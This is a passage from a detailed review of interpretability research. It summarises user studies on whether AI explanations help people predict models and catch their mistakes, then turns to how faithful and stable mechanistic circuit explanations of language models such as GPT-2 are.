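Some of this preference came from misunderstanding the word "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each added condition makes the rule apply to more cases, when in fact the rule applies to fewer. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that tested whether people understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (0.28), though the mushroom result is based on only ten pairs of rules.

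Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish plausibility from comprehensibility, which they define as how accurately people apply a model to new cases. Nobody in their experiments had to apply a rule, so the results are not evidence that longer rules are easier to use. The earlier studies they review had mixed results. Huysmans and colleagues found that people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models. In an experiment with 100 students, Allahyari and Lavesson found that participants judged larger models more understandable when the subject was employment, which they knew something about, but less understandable when it was contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, medical experts rejected a program's rules because they were too short, and preferred an explanation that showed the weight of every symptom.

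Familiarity with the subject would explain much of this pattern. A doctor already knows how the symptoms fit together, so a longer list is only slightly harder to take in, and a missing symptom looks like an error. For someone new to the subject, every item is a new concept. Features inside a neural network may be unfamiliar to almost everyone, which is a reason to expect that results from newcomers apply to these features better than results from doctors do.

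People can also prefer detail for bad reasons. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people two answers from a language model that retrieves documents, one objectively better than the other. Many judged the worse answer more trustworthy when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Recent studies of reading load have mostly used reasoning traces, the text that many language models write before they answer. A trace may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer, but people do read traces as explanations. Traces are often very long. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement in which one small model's traces averaged over 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematical questions.

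Readers find reasoning traces hard to follow. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants complained that the traces were repetitive and had no summary. When a model went back and corrected itself, several participants couldn't tell which premises led to which conclusions.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate one of four kinds of reasoning trace, 25 per kind. DeepSeek R1's raw traces scored 4.65 for mental demand and 4.58 for frustration, while summaries of under 100 words scored 2.87 and 2.04. People also said they understood the reasoning better from the summaries, but the study did not test whether they did.

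It isn't obvious how much of this load comes from the reasoning and how much from its presentation. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies cognitive load theory to language models. In this theory, intrinsic load is the difficulty of the task itself, and extraneous load is the effort caused by poor presentation. If most of the load is extraneous, better presentation could help people take in more without shortening the explanation.

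Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the format of an explanation affects how well people can check it. Each of 125 undergraduates checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, in one of four formats that presented the same reasoning. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. These percentages are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%. A better measure is how often students found the faulty step, which was 66.1% with text and 85.2% with the graph. Students took 64.7 seconds per solution with text and 57.9 with the graph, but this difference was not significant.

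So presentation alone can make a substantial difference, at least for solutions of four to seven steps. The graph format also included a summary of the problem, matching colours and buttons for moving through the steps, and we can't tell from the study which of these helped.

Felder and colleagues worked with longer traces. Their tool, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide a trace into phases and summarise each one, and readers can click through to the original text. Eighteen people used two versions of the tool and the raw text. One version significantly reduced their reported workload, from a median of 20.5 to 12.5. People described the model's strategy somewhat better with either version than with the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". The tool did not save a significant amount of time. It also did not help people judge whether the model's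 answer was right, but 17 of the 18 could already do this with the raw text, so there was little room to improve.

Felder and colleagues also tried a diagram of nodes and links, but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. In dense traces, following the crossing lines offered no advantage over reading left to right or top to bottom. A graph that helps with seven steps may therefore not help with several hundred, which is closer to what a reader of an attribution graph faces.

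Showing detail gradually seems to work better than showing it all at once. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared summaries of the data behind a model with detailed explanations, which readers either saw all at once or could open step by step. Those who opened the detail step by step read significantly more than those who got summaries, and reported a similar cognitive load. Those who saw everything at once did not consistently write better critiques than those who saw only a summary. Participants still preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have removed detail they were able to read.

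## Does a readable explanation help people predict a model and catch its mistakes?

An explanation can be easy to read without being useful. Several of the studies of reading load asked people how hard they found an explanation, but not what they could do with it. People might want to use an explanation to predict what the model will output or to notice when that output is wrong, and an explanation can help with one but not the other.

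### Three levels of testing

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels by how closely each test resembles real use.

In an application-grounded test, the intended users do the real task. If a program's explanations are supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use them to diagnose it. Success is strong evidence that the explanations work for that task, but weaker evidence about other tasks. The test also takes a lot of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the program's explanations with ones people wrote, but few of the studies below did this.

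In a human-grounded test, such as the experiments about aliens, lay people do a simplified task. Researchers can recruit many more people this way and keep everything constant except the explanation. They might show people two explanations and ask which is better, or use one of two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, the usual way to measure simulatability, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change to get a different output.

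A functionally grounded test involves no people. The researcher calculates a proxy for how interpretable a model is, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the measure. Without such experiments, a researcher who halves the depth of a tree hasn't shown that people understand it any better.

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that results at each level would inform the others, so that tests that are easier to run could replace the more demanding ones. This works only if the same explanations do well at each level.

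### The price of a third bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk. They preregistered them, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler version of the model calculated the price in dollars as

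$$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-260{,}000.$$

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others saw a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and they saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight facts. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so almost any difference between the groups that saw one had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

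After ten practice apartments, participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have made better estimates by following it closely.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-input model predicted $1,190,000 because its formula includes the number of bathrooms but not the number of bedrooms. The other, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted $1,516,000. Participants would have done better to depart from the model's predictions for these apartments.

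For predicting the model, the table compares the simple, visible model with the other three versions. For following the model, it compares the simple, visible model with the eight-input model whose coefficients were hidden. The rows about the three-bathroom apartment compare everyone who saw coefficients with everyone who didn't.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
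| Participants | 1,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Predicting the model | better (p < 0.001) | better (p < 0.001) | not tested | not tested |
| Following it on ordinary apartments | no clear difference (p = 0.50) | no clear difference (p = 0.63) | no clear difference (p = 0.38) | not tested |
| Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment | worse (p = 0.003) | worse (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.85) | worse (p < 0.001) |
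| The same, with a warning | not tested | not tested | not tested | no clear difference (p = 0.996) |

People could predict the simple, visible model better. But people who saw all eight coefficients predicted the model worse than the other groups did, so visibility alone didn't help. They also did worst at following the model on ordinary apartments.

Participants with the simple, visible model rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

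People who could see the model's coefficients were worse at correcting its mistake, although many people expect transparency to help with this. The effect was small. The statistics for the first experiment imply a difference of roughly $37,000 on a prediction of about $1.5 million.

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, and could then revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says 800,000, sees a prediction of 1,000,000 and settles on 900,000 has moved half the distance. People moved about as far for the simple, visible model as for the hidden one with eight inputs, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistake.

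Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why the harm had disappeared. One is information overload. People who are busy with coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, whereas people who have already priced it themselves have had a chance to see this. The other is anchoring on their guess of the model's prediction, which participants in the first two experiments could still see while they estimated the price. Those who understood the model had guessed its prediction accurately, so for the unusual apartments they saw a number that was much too high.

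The fourth experiment left out the guess, and people who saw the coefficients were again worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants were also told, in red text, that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and those who saw the coefficients did as well as those who didn't. On a second, even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, those who saw the coefficients may still have done slightly worse (p = 0.10).

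This result fits the overload theory, but besides directing people's attention, the message identified the odd facts and included a request to take them into account. The experiment is therefore better evidence for flagging unusual inputs than for any theory of why transparency did harm. Flagging such inputs in practice would require a second system that can recognise them.

The experiments tested lay people with one linear model. People with the two-input version could also see six facts that the model ignored, and may have thought it crude. Transparency did help the researchers catch the mistake. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the coefficients and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms. But they were looking for weaknesses and had plenty of time, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

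### Which explanations improve prediction?

Unlike the apartment model, neural networks are too large to show in full, so people usually get explanations of individual outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on two networks. One sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year.

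The explanations were:

- LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum of a few words or facts.
- Anchor, which gives a condition under which the network nearly always produces the same output.
- A prototype, which is a similar example that the network compares the input with.
- A decision boundary explanation, which lists small edits that eventually reverse the output.
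- A combination of all four.

A simulation test can easily reveal the output that people are supposed to predict. LIME's explanation of an input, for instance, displays the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some inputs and tested people on others. Students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. In a separate counterfactual test, they saw an input and its output and predicted the network's output on an edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

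The researchers also chose the inputs so that the network was wrong on half of them. Otherwise a student could have scored well by judging the reviews correctly, without learning anything about the network.

The 32 students gave 2,166 responses. Before they saw explanations, they predicted the network correctly 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to their accuracy across both tests, and how students rated it, from 1 to 7, for showing why the system reached its answer.

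| Explanation | Change, reviews | Change, incomes | Rating, reviews | Rating, incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Only the result for LIME on the income data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the data by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points, which was also significant. But chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, and they found two. The margins of error were wide, between 8 and 13 points either way, so most of these comparisons could have missed a real improvement of five points. The study is good evidence that none of these explanations helps a great deal, but it doesn't show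 that most of them are useless.

One of the failures shows that an accurate explanation may not help people predict how a network will respond to an edit. The network had marked "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. Anchor's explanation of the original was the single word "bittersweet". That word may well have been enough for a positive verdict, but readers can't tell from this what happens when it is missing. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the change after seeing their explanations.

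The students' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. For incomes, the combination had the second-highest rating but barely improved accuracy. For reviews, an extra rating point was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there could be a weak relationship or none.

Explanations of real networks may also be false, so when someone fails a simulation test, we can't tell whether the explanation or the reader was at fault. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating the AI. Each participant saw 40 wavy curves, 20 for practice and 20 for the test. A small peak or valley added somewhere in each curve determined its class, and a coloured band marked where to look.

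The 200 participants predicted the class. They received the true answer as feedback in the practice round but not in the test. The band covered the deciding region exactly for some participants and overlapped it by only 85%, 70% or 55% for others.

People predicted the class correctly 69.0% of the time with fully correct bands, then 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the overlap fell. Guessing would give 50%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that decided the class. The band showed people where to look without identifying the pattern, much as shading the word "boring" in a film review doesn't show how the network uses it.

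### When people have to make the decision themselves

A simulation test makes people pay attention to the explanation because they can't do the task without it, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether this matters in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question with 75% accuracy. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

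In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation used photographs or ingredient lists, and 62% said they would prefer to use the AI that showed photographs. In the other experiment, 102 people gave their own answers with or without the AI's help, and 63% of those who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with lists.

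So the simulation test didn't reveal that one explanation left people with more mistakes when they made real decisions, and the people making those decisions preferred that explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that the lists took more effort to think through. People had to make that effort to predict the AI, but when making their own decisions they could skip it and accept the AI's answer.

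People can also spot an error quickly from a photograph. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone comparing the pictures could see that they showed different food.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often people believe incorrect AI predictions. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people, on four methods for explaining image classification. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps that highlight important regions, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs. In one task, participants judged whether a prediction of a bird's species was right. They saw the prediction and its explanation, but not the species names.

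| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

The last column, which shows the difference between the other two figures, is the most useful because an explanation that makes people believe everything raises both of those figures. An explanation helps people catch mistakes only if it increases the difference.

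Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations lead people to trust a model even when it is wrong. Their data don't quite establish this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had no basis for judging. Buçinca and colleagues did include such a group, and people who saw explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5).

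*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the HIVE studies for departing from the procedure that prototype models use, for example by hiding the similarity scores and dividing the prototypes by class. The objection is fair, but people in pilot studies found ProtoTree's full tree of 511 decision points overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions.

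Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people may hardly read explanations. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with highlighted data, a bar chart, a written explanation or no explanation.

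The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation that told participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw this test failed it. The case was unusually easy, and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But short reading times were common across the study. Participants spent under five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

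In one study, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Written explanations persuaded people most. Among participants with no experience of AI, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text was convincing but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Participants with experience did better, at 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different study and analysed these patterns afterwards, so the comparison between groups still needs to be tested in a study designed for it.

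### Why the measures come apart

Predicting a model and catching its mistakes require different knowledge. A person can predict the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment from the formula alone, by adding 1,050,000 for the bathrooms to 726,000 for the floor space and subtracting 260,000. To see that the answer is absurd, they have to know something about apartments that the formula leaves out, and think of it at the right moment. An explanation provides the formula, but it may not prompt anyone to compare the result with what they know.

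The HIVE studies directly compared how well people could identify a model's answer and the correct answer. In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation. When the model was wrong about a bird, people using GradCAM heatmaps identified the model's answer 53.6% of the time, but the correct answer only 26.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the heatmaps were of some help in predicting the model's answer but almost none in judging whether it was right.

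Satisfaction is a separate measure, because people usually rate an explanation without knowing how well they did with it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes objective understanding, which researchers test with a task, from subjective understanding, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their own understanding at several points. The average rating fell from 3.8 out of 5 after the task to 3.5 once participants had seen their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

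People also can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, ratings were associated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If that holds more widely, ratings are least informative when the explanations might be wrong, which is when a developer most needs the ratings.

Ratings and performance sometimes improve together. *SimXAI* (2026) describes an addition to TalkToModel, a system that answers users' questions about a model in conversation. Over 30 sessions, people answered more questions correctly with the addition (84.1% on average) and rated the system more highly. However, the study tested whether people could get information from the system, which they can judge for themselves more easily than whether a model has made a mistake. The best format can also depend on the reader. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness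 of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), participants with little experience of computer science predicted a system's behaviour better from text than from a decision tree or a program.

### What a sound study needs

The choice of baseline determines what a study can show. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment, people answered correctly 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Comparing only the first and last figures would attribute a gain of 28 percentage points to explanations, when 22 of those points came from the recommendations.

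The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations still did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) uses the term "complementary team performance" for when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Spillner and colleagues' participants didn't achieve it either, since they were right 72.3% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for interpretability research that includes beating standard baselines, using realistic settings and naming an audience.

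The sample must be large enough to detect a difference that would matter. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Detecting half that difference would take about four times as many people. With smaller samples, a nonsignificant result often means only that the study had too few people to detect an effect.

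The main outcome should be something people do, such as predicting an output or rejecting a wrong recommendation. Nauta and colleagues list several such tests besides forward simulation. In one, called teaching ability, people learn from explanations and then predict the model's outputs without them. Ratings can't replace these tests, but they are worth collecting because people may not use an explanation they dislike.

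Realistic errors are the hardest requirement to meet. Hase and Bansal were right to make the network wrong half the time, because they wanted to know whether people could predict it. But that design can't show whether people stay alert when mistakes are rare. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a participant who sees 50 cases will see one error on average, so researchers need a great many participants or very long sessions. The order of the cases also matters, because people trust a model less after they have seen it make a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore put the unusual apartments last.

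Researchers also have to avoid making people more attentive than they would normally be. Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud while they judged the meals. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the simulation test, even though they were now making their own decisions. Talking about the explanations probably made the participants think harder about them.

Finally, some effects of explanations appear only when people stop using the AI. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) examines cases where an AI gives correct advice with an incorrect explanation. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, participants classified buildings by architectural style, and those who had seen incorrect explanations performed worse when they later did the task alone. Measuring only the decisions people made with the AI's help would have missed this effect.

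## When can a reader rely on an explanation?

Readers often can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so they depend on how the researchers produced and tested it. A reliable explanation must be both true and stable, but an explanation can be one without the other. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilos too many is stable but wrong. The bank's salary explanation is similar, because every analyst who looked only at past applications could reach it. Instability also suggests that an explanation may be untrue. If one analysis attributes a decision to the early layers of a network and another attributes it to the late layers, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

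### How researchers test a circuit

Much of the research on reliability concerns one task. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. According to them, these heads find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

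To test a circuit like this, researchers keep it running, disable the rest of the model, and see whether the answer survives. Setting the other parts to zero is crude, because later parts may depend on their usual activity. A common alternative is to take replacement activity from a contrasting input:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the probability of each possible next word.
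2. Run it on a similar sentence with a different answer, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and record the activity of every part.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite everything outside the circuit with the activity from step 2.
4. Compare the new probabilities with those from step 1.

If the circuit determines the model's output, the model should still answer "Mary", even though its other components now carry information from a sentence whose answer is "John".

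Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

$$f=1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

Here $p(w)$ is the full model's probability for the word $w$, and $q(w)$ is the probability after the overwriting. $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}$ is the divergence when the researcher overwrites every connection, leaving an empty circuit. So $f=1$ for a perfect match and $f=0$ for an empty circuit.

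Suppose, for simplicity, that "Mary" and "John" are the only possible words. The full model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.7 and 0.3. With every connection overwritten, the model behaves as if it had read the contrasting sentence and gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.7}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}\approx 0.026,\qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{cut}}=0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.2}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.8}\approx 0.832,$$

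and $f\approx 1-0.026/0.832\approx 0.97$.

These scores are easy to misread. A circuit that gave each name a probability of 0.5 would score 0.77 even though it couldn't do the task, because a score of zero corresponds to a model that gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

Khadka adds two checks. Removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of connections of the same size should fail the test that the circuit passes.

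### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can still explain only part of how a model produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit is faithful by itself, but an engineer who knew about only one of them and removed it would not stop the behaviour.

They therefore define two more criteria. Let $F$ measure how strongly a model or circuit prefers the right name to the wrong one, $M$ be the whole model, and $C$ the circuit. The circuit is complete if removing any set $K$ of its parts affects the circuit and the model alike, so that

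$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K$. In the imaginary model, removing the known circuit leaves that explanation with nothing, while the model carries on with its second copy.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary parts. For each part $v$, there must be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The definition includes $K$ because of backups. If a circuit contains both copies, removing a part of one copy changes nothing until the other copy is gone.

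When Wang and colleagues disabled all the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

The circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. It also looked complete when researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups with the same function. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and when the researchers searched for the most damaging ones, they found a set whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, almost as large as the model's original preference of 3.56. All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

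A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, came even closer to the full model's performance, with a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.46. Removing parts at random easily showed that this circuit was incomplete, so someone who looked only at faithfulness would have chosen the worse explanation.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model drops repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's second appearance, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John's name instead. These sentences played no part in finding the circuit, so the successful prediction is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly true, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of the sentences without it.

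### What a high score leaves open

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same test. They also retested the circuit for names. Its score was 87% in the original study, but other reasonable versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

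The tests measure different things, so the difference between their results isn't simply measurement error. Setting activity to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to supply it, while replacing activity with activity from similar sentences leaves that information in place. A reader who sees only "87%" can't tell whether the circuit explains why the model outputs a name at all or only which name it outputs.

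Averages can also hide large differences between inputs. Miller and colleagues measured scores of tens of thousands of percent for a few sentences. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that these extreme values are mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's preference for one answer over the other by the model's, so it becomes very large when the model's preference is close to zero. If the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100%, though the two differ by only 0.20.

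More seriously, some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the false positives that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, a simple classifier identified the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews using the activity of an untrained language model with random weights. Presumably the model's activity still contained enough information about the words for the classifier to learn from.

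*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites several tests in which the features that sparse autoencoders found in random networks scored about as well for interpretability as those found in trained networks. A high score is therefore much more convincing if the same method gets a low score on a random network.

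Even changing a feature and watching the output can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which researchers edit a mixture of two patterns of activity. The first varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, while the second affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes information from the first pattern to the second, so the answer changes as the researchers predicted, but through a route that the unedited model doesn't use.

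### How many explanations fit one network?

A circuit that passed every test would be more convincing if no other circuit could pass them all. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper led by Maxime Méloux, examined whether a behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation, using networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", answering yes if exactly one of its two inputs was yes.

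Researchers can search for explanations of a network's behaviour in two ways. They can look for circuits that reproduce the behaviour and then work out which logical step each unit performs, or they can start from a possible algorithm and look for places in the network where it might run. In one study, the first search found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. These had an average of about 536 possible readings each, which makes 45,543 explanations. The second search found another 159.

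Two explanations of a network can predict the same output for every input and still differ on what the units in the middle compute. For example, one might be "at least one input is yes, and not both are", and the other "the first is yes and the second isn't, or the second is yes and the first isn't".

The counts may overstate the practical problem, since many of the 45,543 explanations could differ in only one small step. But larger networks had more competing explanations, so researchers can't expect fewer in real language models.

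### Does the circuit change when someone repeats the analysis?

Researchers can repeat an analysis of a language model and compare the results, even though nobody can list every explanation of the model. They usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections across the two. If two circuits have ten connections each and share five, their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

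Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a Meta language model with about a billion weights. For each task, they randomly drew 100 new datasets from the original examples and looked for a circuit with each one. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56.

Changing the method's settings made a larger difference. In one task, Llama had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. Two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, which matched the model's answers about equally often (80% and 81%). The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.09. Their difference in size limits the overlap to at most 0.36, but seven of the smaller circuit's 10 connections were also missing from the larger one.

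Circuits differ between samples partly because a connection's importance varies from sentence to sentence. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of this importance was often about half its average, even when Méloux and colleagues calculated it exactly. With the fast approximations that researchers normally use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Researchers then keep only the connections that score above a cut-off, so a small difference in score can change the circuit. If the cut-off is 0.50, a connection that scores 0.51 on one sample and 0.49 on the next appears in the first circuit but not the second.

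Some of this variation is avoidable. Wu and colleagues developed a different way of scoring connections, which produced circuits that were at least as stable as before when they resampled the data, and often more so. However, in a task about matching verbs to singular or plural nouns, GPT-2 small's circuits still fell into two groups with almost no overlap, depending on the sentence template. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model really uses different circuits for different templates. If so, the instability reflects how the model works, and it was a mistake to expect one circuit for the whole task.

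Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what this would mean for a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would have written an incompatible one. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves.

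The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers. The next, at 28%, attributed it to a few parts in the late layers. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73% of the time, or 59% when both used the same measure of circuit quality. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at their location, the statements still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information, but perhaps not enough for a legal document.

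The study covers one old, small model and one task. It also counts every combination of settings equally, while real analysts would probably favour a few popular ones and so agree more often. But that agreement would come from shared habits and wouldn't show that the popular settings give the right answer.

### The coffee feature that fired on coffins

Feature labels can also fail much more obviously. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders with a public model, Llama 3.1, and public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. Another language model had written the labels from examples.

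The replication went well at first. A feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

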